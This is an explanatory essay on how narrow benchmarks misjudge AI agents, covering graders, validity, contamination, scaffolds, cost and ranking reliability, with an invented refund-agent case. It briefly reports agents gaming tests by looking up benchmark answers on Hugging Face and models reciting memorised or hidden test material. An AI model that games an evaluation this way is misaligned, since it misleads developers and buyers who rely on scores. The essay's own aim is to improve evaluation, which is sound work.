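# How narrow evaluations misjudge AI agents, and what standardised evaluation requires

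## What an agent's score measures

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies use agents to write and repair software, search the web, analyse scientific data and deal with customers. Evaluating an agent means giving it tasks under known conditions and measuring how well it does them. Most evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, and most produce a single score, the percentage of tasks the agent completed. Developers use that score to see whether a change helped, and buyers use it to choose between products.

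The word "agent" has no settled definition. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, summarise a workshop of over 40 experts who found no consensus on one. They suggest treating agency as a matter of degree, based on how autonomously a system works, how much it learns and how far it pursues goals. For testing, the important difference is that an agent acts rather than only answering, as an ordinary chatbot does.

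A tester can evaluate a model that answers questions by sending a prompt and checking the response. An agent chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives this as one reason agents are harder to evaluate. El Filali and Bedar (2026) write in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that testing a model means asking whether its output is correct, while testing an agent means asking whether the system behaved correctly over time and within its constraints.

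A language model alone only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which consists of prompts, tools and control code. The scaffold gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. *Messier* (2026), a collection of agent runs from many benchmarks, therefore defines an agent as one model paired with one scaffold, so the same model with a different scaffold is a different agent. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), which tests whether agents can build climate models, compares complete systems for the same reason.

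### One run from start to finish

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a customer-service benchmark whose tasks are short enough to follow from beginning to end. In one of them a customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions on sale. If the shop allows only one of the two, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, and wants to hear both sums. A second language model plays Davis from a written brief that the agent never sees. (The brief adds that Davis is in debt, sad and not inclined to chat.)

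The environment is everything the agent can act on, here a mock shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders in its databases. The agent has fifteen tools, seven of which can change the databases, and a document setting out the shop's policy. A customer may return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so Davis has to choose between returning the bottle for a $54.04 refund and making the exchange, which would save $41.64.

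A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. In this run, the agent questions Davis, looks up the order, works out the sums and, if all goes well, calls the tool that files the return. The evaluation harness, the software that gives the agent its tasks and collects the scores, records every message, tool call and result in a transcript. Some writers, including Anthropic, also call the scaffold an "agent harness", but the scaffold is part of what the evaluation harness tests.

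Next comes the grader, which is whatever test, comparison or judge decides if the run succeeded. The grader in τ-bench works mainly from the outcome, meaning the state in which the agent left the shop's databases, since an agent can announce a refund that it never made. It performs two checks, each worth 0 or 1, and multiplies them:

r = r_action × r_output

The first term is 1 only if the final databases match the single correct version, in which the bottle's return is the only change. The second term is 1 only if the agent's messages to Davis contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Each run therefore scores either 1 or 0. The main benchmark score is the average over all tasks, including 115 in the retail set.

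Even this careful design can produce the wrong score. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent might file the return without asking Davis to confirm it, which breaks the shop's policy, and still score 1. Conversely, an agent that did everything right but told Davis "about $54" would score 0. A grader has outcome validity when it reports success if, and only if, the agent did the task. These two errors show that matching two numbers doesn't meet that standard.

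### A result under particular conditions

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, describe a score as the output of a pipeline, not a direct observation of capability. A fault anywhere in the pipeline affects the score. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, list many influences on an agent's score that have little to do with the model's ability, including a provider's content filter that blocks a request before the model sees it, the scaffold's rule for dropping old messages when the history grows too long, and the code that repairs or discards a badly formed tool call.

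Zhu and colleagues imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same scaffold under the same conditions, the gap is evidence of a difference between the models in that set-up. If each ran in a scaffold that its developers had tuned for it, the gap is between two complete products, and nobody can tell how much of it comes from the models. Zhu and colleagues compare the first case to a wind tunnel. Engineers can compare two wings in a wind tunnel because both face the same airflow, but the results may not hold in conditions they did not test.

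A score describes how one system performed on one set of tasks under one set of conditions. Any wider claim is an inference and needs its own support. Even generalising to other tasks of the same sort adds uncertainty. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) summarised its work on statistical models for evaluation in *New Report*, which distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the items in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar items. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Predicting how an agent will perform with a firm's own customers requires a further inference that these statistics do not cover, because those customers may make requests quite unlike anything in the benchmark.

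### Few tasks, one setting, one measure

Evaluations are narrow in three main ways. An evaluation may cover few kinds of task, and an agent that does well on a Python benchmark may be unable to program in any other language. It may use a single setting, and an agent that books flights today may break when the booking website changes its layout. Or it may report a single measure, such as the share of problems solved, even though two agents can solve about the same share while one costs fifty times as much to run.

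All three examples come from *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), in which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton University argued that a narrow focus on accuracy had led researchers to build needlessly complex and costly agents. To test this, they re-ran three elaborate coding agents (LDB, LATS and Reflexion) on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and compared them with deliberately simple baselines. One baseline called the model again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests. Another, which they named "warming", did the same but made the model's output slightly more random on each retry.

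Warming was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents, with no significant difference. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Researchers who looked only at accuracy had been crediting planning and self-reflection with gains that simply retrying could also produce. The paper does not settle whether these techniques help on harder programming tasks, and its models are long out of date. Even so, if retrying raises accuracy, researchers cannot tell which design is better without also comparing costs.

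The same paper shows how an agent can rely on a benchmark's fixed setting. At the time, an agent called STeP led WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of familiar websites, with a score of 35.8%. STeP's developers had written a rule for reaching a user's profile on the copy of Reddit by adding a set ending to the web address. The rule would stop working if the site changed its address format. Kapoor and colleagues do not accuse the developers of cheating, since STeP was meant to handle tasks known beforehand. But the score would have misled a buyer who took it as a forecast for unfamiliar websites.

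Several of the same researchers built on this criticism in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), running nine models on nine benchmarks for a total of 21,730 runs. They published cost alongside accuracy and searched transcripts for behaviour that scores don't show. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds measures of reliability, which cover how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent performs and how bad its failures are.

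### Scores that are too high and scores that are too low

If narrow tests always flattered agents, a cautious buyer could mark every score down and move on. The errors run both ways.

Some scores are too high because the agent bypassed the task. In the transcripts behind the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and colleagues found agents that looked up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, instead of working them out. Other scores are too high because the grader checks too little. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a case in which a made-up set of records scored as high as the correct one because the grader checked only the form of the submission. In the same work, seven models submitted byte-for-byte identical output because the scaffold made the decisions that mattered, so the results could not be used to rank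 the models.

The clearest example of a score that was too low comes from CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it. A researcher at the company then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that no agent could reproduce exactly. After repairs to the benchmark, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic changed the grading and the scaffold together, so the two scores do not show how much each change contributed.

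Dong and colleagues looked for errors of this kind more systematically. They took 150 runs that five benchmarks for web and desktop agents had marked as failures, and had two AI models and two groups of people check them. Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task and the grader had missed it. In the other seven the task was broken, for instance because it asked for the battery level of a machine that had no battery data. The error rate ranged from none in 24 on WorkArena to five in 23 on WebArena, though these samples are small. The audit covered only failures, so it cannot show how many recorded successes were wrong, or therefore whether the scores were too low on balance.

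Benchmarks also tend to leave out the help an agent would get in practice. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which an agent wrote a small application and published it in Apple's App Store. Researchers had to step in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. An automated benchmark could easily have counted each of those four as a failure by the agent.

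### A refund agent at 80%

Suppose that a firm is deciding whether an agent may handle refund requests without human review. The case is invented, but the decision is an ordinary one. The agent scored 80% on a test of 50 tasks, which means that it completed 40 and failed ten. Should the same rate hold in use, about 200 of every 1,000 requests would go wrong, and that alone might settle the matter. But the firm has no particular reason to expect the same rate, and from the 80% by itself it cannot work out any of the following:

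- How many of the 50 tasks were refunds. The airline set in τ-bench happens to have exactly 50 tasks, and they mix refunds with bookings, changes and cancellations. If ten of the firm's 50 were refunds, the agent could have failed every one of them and still scored 80%.
- Whether the agent on offer is the one that took the test, with the same model version, scaffold, tools and instructions.
- What the grader let through. A refund of the right amount to a customer whose identity the agent never checked may have counted as a success.
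- Whether the ten failures would be the same ten next time. An agent that always fails on, say, split payments needs one rule that sends those cases to a person. An agent that fails one time in five on everything has no such remedy, and with one run per task the firm cannot tell them apart.
- How the agent copes when customers word the same request differently, or when the payment service times out.
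- Whether the agent can recognise a case that it is likely to get wrong, and pass it on.
- What each request costs to process.
- How bad the failures are. Turning down a valid refund annoys a customer, who can complain. Paying a large sum to the wrong account may be impossible to reverse.

The last item has been observed in practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the researchers' earlier tests of 14 models on a limited set of benchmarks, including τ-bench. When they checked the τ-bench transcripts for broken rules, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, but the accuracy scores did not reveal them. The comment adds that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work but still be inadequate on its own. The firm in this example wants its agent, which has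 80% accuracy, to work without that person.

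## Stating the claim and choosing the tasks

The refund firm had a score of 80%, but nobody had written down what the score would need to show before the agent could work alone. An evaluator should write this down before choosing any test. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), starts with the purpose of the evaluation, then defines what it should measure, and only then turns to benchmarks. The guide covers automated tests of language models, but says that much of its advice also applies to agents. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) also lists the "evaluated subject", the system that the claim is about.

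The refund firm has to decide whether the agent may pay refunds without an employee checking them. The ability to test is whether the agent can work out from the order, the policy and the customer's messages if a refund is due, pay the right sum to the right account, and pass on cases it can't settle. The firm should set the failure rate it will accept before it sees any results, because a firm that first sees an 80% success rate tends to adopt 80% as its standard.

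That leaves the range of real tasks, which the firm can take from its own records. Suppose that its last 1,000 refund requests were:

- 600 ordinary returns within the time limit
- 150 orders paid partly with a gift card
- 120 damaged goods
- 80 returns after the time limit
- 50 requests to pay a different account from the one that was charged

A random sample of 50 would contain only two or three requests of the last kind, where a mistake is hardest to reverse. The firm could instead use stratified sampling, drawing ten requests from each group and weighting the results by how common each group is.

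### Construct validity and external validity

Construct validity is the degree to which an evaluation measures the ability it claims to measure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 critical publications, describes a medical evaluation that lacked it. An image classifier seemed to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays. Most of the positive images also showed a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition, and the classifier had learned to spot the drain. Without those images, its performance dropped by over 20%. A hospital would want such a system for untreated patients, who have no drain. A refund test could fail in the same way if every customer who is owed money attaches a receipt, because an agent could pass by looking for receipts.

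External validity is how well a result holds outside the test conditions. A refund test might measure the right ability and still mislead, because real customers ramble or the firm uses a payment system the agent has never encountered.

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. They divide construct validity into several parts. The most important here is content validity, which is whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of the ability being measured. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity. Although 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, almost half of those definitions were contested.

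The exact percentages deserve less weight than the overall pattern, because the reviewers agreed only moderately, and the papers stop at 2024 and leave out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Bean and colleagues also show how a convenient source of tasks can distort a result. A benchmark built from a school mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

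### How the refund claim shrinks

Suppose the firm's test contained only ordinary returns and the agent completed 95% of them. The result supports the claim that this agent, set up in this way, completes about 95% of ordinary returns within the time limit. It does not support the broader claim that the agent can handle refunds, because 400 of every 1,000 requests are of other kinds, and the test provides no evidence about those.

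Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. If the test covers a share c of the job and the agent succeeds on a share s of that part, then:

c × s ≤ success rate on the whole job ≤ c × s + (1 − c)

With c = 0.6 and s = 0.95, the agent's success rate on all refunds could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. Adding more ordinary returns to the test would measure s more precisely but would not narrow the 40-point gap. The firm could assume that the agent does about as well on gift cards and damaged goods, but its conclusion would then depend on that assumption. It could also limit its decision to what the test covered, letting the agent process ordinary returns and sending everything else to staff.

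Published results need the same care. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) matches its test items to occupations in a US government database that lists the work activities in each job. For economists, the AI score is 0.88 out of 1, based on 114 items that involve two of the job's ten relevant activities. For payroll clerks, it is 0.85, based on three items that involve one of six. The paper rightly prints this coverage beside each score, since quoting the 0.85 alone would mean judging a whole occupation on three test items.

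### How much of real work benchmarks cover

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) used the same database to map 43 agent benchmarks, with a total of 72,342 tasks, onto 1,016 US occupations. A language model assigned a sample of the tasks to fields of work and to skills. When two people checked 90 of its assignments, agreement was about 90%.

Benchmark tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management makes up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, so an agent could in principle do it. The benchmarks also concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers. They rarely test interacting with other people, which is most of what a refund agent does.

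Together the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of the fields and 85.4% of the skills. These totals are generous, because a category counts as covered if even one task matches it. The broadest single benchmark, GDPval, covers 47.8% of the fields and 58.5% of the skills, while SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, covers 13.0% and 17.1%. Wang and colleagues add that a task can be relevant to a job without representing it, because 27.0% of the tasks need only one skill, while real jobs usually combine several.

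SWE-bench may still be a good test of programming. A benchmark need not reflect the labour market, and Wang and colleagues accept that better programming agents could speed up other kinds of work. The problem is using a programming score to support a claim about office work. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pattern arises because researchers favour tasks that are easy to state and check. *Best Practice* warns that automated grading creates the same pressure. As a result, benchmarks can miss the tasks users most want help with. Eriksson and colleagues cite a comparison of medical benchmarks with the needs clinicians had reported, which found no benchmarks for the most urgently requested tasks.

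Choosing more representative tasks is laborious but possible. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) started with 2,131 tasks from 287 occupations that use computers, looked for skills that many of them share, and wrote test tasks for each skill. It then measured how much employment the test tasks covered. A firm can follow the same steps on a smaller scale, using its own request log instead of a national database.

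### The case for a few benchmarks

There is a serious argument that narrow coverage does little harm. If the models that do best on one benchmark also do best on most others, they probably share some general ability, and a few good tests will be enough to measure it. A programming benchmark would then rank models roughly correctly for management work too, even though it has no management tasks. Evaluators could save a great deal of money by not building a benchmark for every occupation.

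The data support this argument. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a separate Epoch AI analysis, found that a single weighted sum of benchmark scores captured about half of the variation between models. Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks into one index of general capability.

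But a correlation of 0.73 is of limited use to a buyer. If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with that correlation will rank nearly one pair of models in four in opposite orders. The figure probably also overstates how well the benchmarks agree on the models a buyer would compare, as Epoch AI explains. Some of the benchmarks include models released years apart, and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. A buyer usually chooses between models released within a few months of each other, and their order is much less certain.

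Epoch AI also found a weaker pattern, which was only borderline significant. Some models, mostly Anthropic's Claude models, were better at agent tasks than their general level would suggest, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. This pattern bears on why scores correlate, which may be because one underlying ability drives them, or because developers work separately on each thing their customers want and the scores rise together without a common cause. Epoch AI regards the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second explanation. If that explanation is right, a good score on popular tasks would be weak evidence of how well a model would do a job that no developer has worked on.

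Other researchers have counted the abilities differently. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one earlier study found a single factor and another found three, and it attributes the difference to changing sets of models and to benchmarks that cover too little. The argument that was supposed to dispose of the coverage problem therefore has the same problem. Correlations between benchmarks that mostly test programming, mathematics and reasoning can't show how models would rank on work outside those benchmarks.

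### What survives when tasks are cut

The evidence for rankings is stronger within a single benchmark. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) asked whether evaluators could run fewer of a benchmark's tasks and still learn what the full set would show. The study used data from eight benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had 89 command-line tasks and 101 agents built on 23 scaffolds. The other seven, from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, each had 13 to 38 agents and only two scaffolds.

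Ndzomga held back some agents, used the results of the rest to choose a subset of tasks, and then predicted the held-back agents' full scores from their results on that subset. Rank correlation (ρ) measures whether the predictions put agents in the right order. A second measure, R², tests whether the predicted scores themselves were right:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the predictions were no better than predicting the average score for every agent. Ndzomga repeated the exercise under five protocols that held back different agents.

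| Agents held back | ρ | R² |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, predicted from others on the same scaffold | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| One agent, predicted from all the others | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Each new agent, predicted from earlier ones | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| All agents on one scaffold, predicted from other scaffolds | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

The predicted order of the agents stayed accurate under every protocol, but the predicted scores became much less accurate. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, R² fell below zero for an unseen scaffold, although ρ stayed above 0.90. If a new scaffold adds ten points to every agent's score, for example, the order stays the same but every prediction is off by ten points.

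These results come from the selection method that worked best on each benchmark. Averaged over all the methods, ρ ranged from 0.85 to 0.91 and R² from 0.46 to 0.74. The scaffold can't be the whole explanation either, since the lowest R² came from the random split, which was not designed to introduce new scaffolds. On the smaller benchmarks, a fifth of the agents is only three to eight agents, so some of that drop may be noise.

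Ndzomga recommends limiting the subset to tasks on which past agents succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the information a task gives about differences between agents is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when all attempts succeed or all fail. This filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. It cut the airline set of τ-bench from 50 tasks to 28, with rank correlations of about 0.95 or higher. It did not work on SciCode, where only four of the 65 tasks fell in the middle range.

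### Why a ranking is not enough for the refund firm

This is a cheap and sensible way for a firm with a dozen candidate agents to draw up a shortlist, but it doesn't show whether any of them should pay refunds unsupervised. Three agents that succeed on 95%, 90% and 85% of requests have the same ranking as three that succeed on 60%, 50% and 40%. Ndzomga says the method is inappropriate where somebody needs an absolute measure of capability.

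The filter also removes some of the tasks the firm most needs. Suppose every agent on the market mishandles requests to pay a different account. Those tasks have a success rate of zero, so they can't help rank the agents, and an evaluator who cares only about ranking is right to drop them. But the firm would then choose the best agent without learning that it also sends money to the wrong people. The high rank correlation also doesn't show that the ranking is right for the firm's work, because Ndzomga compared each shortened benchmark with the full one, and the shortened one keeps any gap in what the full one covers.

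A general ranking is less reliable when the job is unusual. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its general index despite being very capable in its own field. Even among the benchmarks that make up the index, the lowest correlation with the overall score was 0.46. A firm that processes refunds for cancelled freight shipments, for example, could drop the most suitable agent from its shortlist because that agent was mediocre at everything else.

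### Public benchmark, private benchmark or the firm's own tasks

A public benchmark is easy to try, other people have usually published results on it, and anyone can inspect the tasks. This openness also leads to contamination, where test material reaches the model before or during the test.

OpenAI helped to create SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public code, but stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an automated search for memorised material in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, models from all three companies could reproduce the original human fix or details of the problem text. GPT-5.2 described one fix exactly after seeing a short fragment of the problem.

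By November 2026 the evidence was more worrying. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compared agents' scores on 89 familiar coding tasks with their scores on slightly altered versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some alterations may have made the tasks harder, so the drops alone do not prove that the models had memorised anything. A music task provides more direct evidence. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden tests.

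The same paper gives a reason to doubt that rankings are safe, because it shows that contamination affects some models far more than others. Ndzomga's defence of rankings relies on a distortion shifting or stretching all scores alike, which leaves their order intact. Among four base models (models before the training that turns them into assistants), ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the highest average over 20 benchmarks, at 85.17. After the researchers gave no credit for test items that each model could recite, its average fell to 68.55, the lowest of the four. This correction is harsh, because a model might have solved some of those items without having seen them. Still, a buyer who trusted the original order could have picked the weakest model.

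Contamination can also happen during the test, as with the agents that looked up answers on Hugging Face. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees, in which the agent's search turns up the benchmark's name, the passage used to write the question, or a page with both the question and its answer.

Public benchmarks also become less useful when they saturate, meaning that the leading models' scores are too close to tell the models apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, it divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's statistical uncertainty to get R, then calculated a saturation index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap disappears. By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

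That count depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to treat a test of n tasks as if it had only √n, which they made to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. If the best model scores 90% on a 100-task benchmark and the fifth scores 86%, their formula gives an index of 0.93, or very high saturation. Counting all 100 tasks would give 0.47, which they class as moderate. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is a better guide than the total of 29 because it changes little with this choice. They also report that larger tests are less saturated, but this partly follows directly from the formula.

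If a benchmark's tasks are valid and the leading agents pass nearly all of them, the agents have probably mastered that job. The saturated benchmark can still be used to confirm that a new agent meets the standard. But scores can also plateau because the tests are faulty. Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed to six points in six months, and OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 difficult problems it audited.

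A private benchmark keeps its questions or answers secret, which lowers the risk of contamination, and OpenAI now argues for more of them. But outsiders can't check whether the tasks are sound, and secrecy may not prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although only four of their 60 were private. A more basic drawback for the refund firm is that somebody else chose the tasks.

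The firm's own past requests match the job far better, and no model is likely to have trained on them. They take more work to prepare, because staff have to remove personal details, rebuild the state of each order and agree on the right outcome, which may differ from what an employee did at the time. A small set also leaves more statistical uncertainty. The firm can limit the work by using public results to discard weak candidates and testing only two or three agents on its own requests. It should keep some of those requests away from whoever tunes the agent, because adjusting the prompts until all 50 test cases pass contaminates the test just as a leak would.

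## Fixing the model, scaffold, tools and budget

The refund firm has cut its list to two or three agents and is ready to test them on its own past requests, but first it has to settle exactly what it is testing. Each agent is one version of a model inside one scaffold, with certain tools, a computer to work on, and limits on time and tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Changing any of these can change the score, so a result applies to the whole combination, which is called the system under test. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page, which tracks scores on a set of command-line tasks, lists each pairing of model and scaffold separately.

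### What to write down

A full record looks pedantic until something goes wrong. Kapoor and colleagues ran into many such problems while building the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). An evaluator should record:

- The model's exact version and the company serving it. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, began serving a newer DeepSeek R1 under the old name on the day of its release. Runs from before and after that day tested different models.
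- The model's numerical precision. A host can store a model more coarsely to save money. By default OpenRouter, which passes requests on to several hosts, could send one request to a 4-bit copy and the next to an 8-bit copy.
- The scaffold, with its version number and the full text of its prompts.
- The tools, and any limits built into them, such as a cut-off for slow commands.
- The reasoning effort, which is how much a model works through a problem before it answers. The software that HAL used to call the models translates "high" effort into 4,096 tokens of reasoning for Anthropic's models. OpenAI doesn't publish what its own settings mean, so "high" at one company can't be matched to "high" at another.
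- The limits on tokens, time, steps and money. Providers also cap how fast a customer can send requests, and if the scaffold doesn't retry, a blocked request can enter the results as a wrong answer.
- The processor and memory.

The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds the sampling settings, which control how random the output is, and whether the model's safeguards were on.

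Prompts need to be recorded word for word because one instruction can change a score. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) ran an agent based on OpenAI's Codex in three environments without changing its code. Rodionov then changed one instruction to encourage the agent to stop and report when it was in difficulty. When it did, a simple program told it to carry on. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, the score rose by between 1.4 and 7.3 points in all four combinations of model and effort. It also rose in seven of eight comparisons on mazes, but barely changed on Terminal-Bench. The altered agent used more tokens, so some of the gain may come from working longer. Two testers could still report using the same model and scaffold but get scores up to about seven points apart because of one instruction.

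### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

An evaluator has to run the same model in several scaffolds to learn what a scaffold contributes, and run several models in the same scaffold to compare them fairly. Before HAL, few people had done either. Only two of the nine benchmarks Kapoor and colleagues chose already had results for four or more of the models they tested in a common scaffold.

Their harness accepts any agent that provides one standard function, which takes in a task and returns an answer. This keeps the agent's code separate from the benchmark's, so researchers can run several scaffolds on one benchmark and reuse a scaffold across benchmarks. The harness gives each task its own isolated machine, runs hundreds of machines at once and logs the tokens and cost of every model call. Evaluations that used to take weeks finished in hours. Three of the benchmarks cover web navigation, three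 scientific work, two programming and one customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. At that cost, Kapoor and colleagues could afford only one run per task in most cases, and the models all date from 2025, so the comparisons are now more useful than the scores.

One study compared scaffolds built for a particular benchmark with a general scaffold used unchanged across benchmarks. With the model held fixed, the specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 programming tasks. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24. Some of the score gaps are suspiciously large. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 46% on the programming tasks with the specialised scaffold and 0% with the general one. Changing a model's instructions doesn't remove its ability to fix bugs, so the general scaffold probably failed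 to work with o3 at all. The score gaps therefore reflect both the value of specialised design and incompatibility between model and scaffold.

HAL's most quoted cost figure comes from Online Mind2Web, where one system cost nine times as much as another for about the same accuracy. But those two systems differ in both model and scaffold. The full results for the two models make it possible to separate them:

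| Model | SeeAct scaffold | Browser-Use scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42%, $171 | 32%, $736 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37%, $246 | 40%, $1,577 |

The ninefold gap is between the top left and bottom right cells. Browser-Use cost about four times as much as SeeAct with GPT-5 and six times as much with Sonnet 4. Which model does better also depends on the scaffold. GPT-5 leads in SeeAct and Sonnet 4 leads in Browser-Use, though GPT-5's lead is small enough to be chance in a single run of 300 tasks.

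### Effort and cost

Kapoor and colleagues also compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of them. In the abstract, they describe higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference, we would expect ties or losses in at least 18 of the 36 comparisons. The result is therefore weak evidence that higher effort reduces accuracy, and fair evidence that it didn't reliably help these models.

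HAL's result may not hold for other models or harder problems. The international network's guide says that more effort generally improves performance, especially in advanced mathematics, and Rodionov reports that in earlier work on ARC-AGI-3 a better model or more effort often mattered more than the choice of scaffold variant. A newer result looks more like HAL's. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for a benchmark of how code quality declines in AI-assisted projects, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 32 of the 196 checkpoints (16.3%) at extra-high effort and 29 (14.8%) at medium. The extra-high run cost nearly three times as much, and the two entries also used different versions of the Codex scaffold.

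HAL plots a cost-accuracy frontier. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent, or mixture of agents, achieves higher accuracy for the same cost. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.1, was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. It cost $15 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for GPT-5, and was rarely accurate enough to justify the higher price.

But an agent on the frontier may still not be good enough to use. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier in seven of the nine benchmarks, largely because it was cheap. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, it scored 24%, while the best agents scored 54%. The refund firm has set a failure rate it can accept, so it should discard every agent that exceeds that rate before comparing prices. It should also keep the token counts, because prices change. The price of o3 fell by 80% after its release. When Kapoor and colleagues counted tokens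 instead of dollars, Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks.

As of November 2026, the HAL leaderboard had grown to 26,597 runs, but the team had stopped adding new models in order to work on reliability. The later entries weaken the case for specialised scaffolds. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need web research, the general scaffold holds the top three places, and it ties for first on the airline set of τ-bench.

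### Ranking systems and ranking models

A table of scores for complete systems can be sound while the ranking of models that readers take from it is not. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured the difference using HAL's data. They asked how far a ranking would survive a change to other tasks and scaffolds of the same sort. For models on a single benchmark, their measure is:

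reliability = M ÷ (M + MT/t + MS/s + E/(t × s))

M is the variation from lasting differences between models. MT is the variation from particular models suiting particular tasks, MS is the variation from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and E is the remaining variation. The benchmark has t tasks and s scaffolds. A reliability of 1 means the ranking reflects only lasting differences between models, and 0 means it reflects none of them.

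Adding tasks shrinks two of the error terms but does not change MS/s. If the fit between model and scaffold varies as much as the models themselves do (MS = M), then with two scaffolds reliability cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 + ½), or 0.67, however many tasks are added. On Online Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Across HAL's benchmarks, extra tasks could add at most about 0.10.

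Reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for models and from 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems, where a good fit between model and scaffold counts as a real advantage. A firm buying a finished product can therefore trust such a ranking much more than a developer choosing a model to build a scaffold around. The figures are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The estimate of how well scaffolds agree on Online Mind2Web was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

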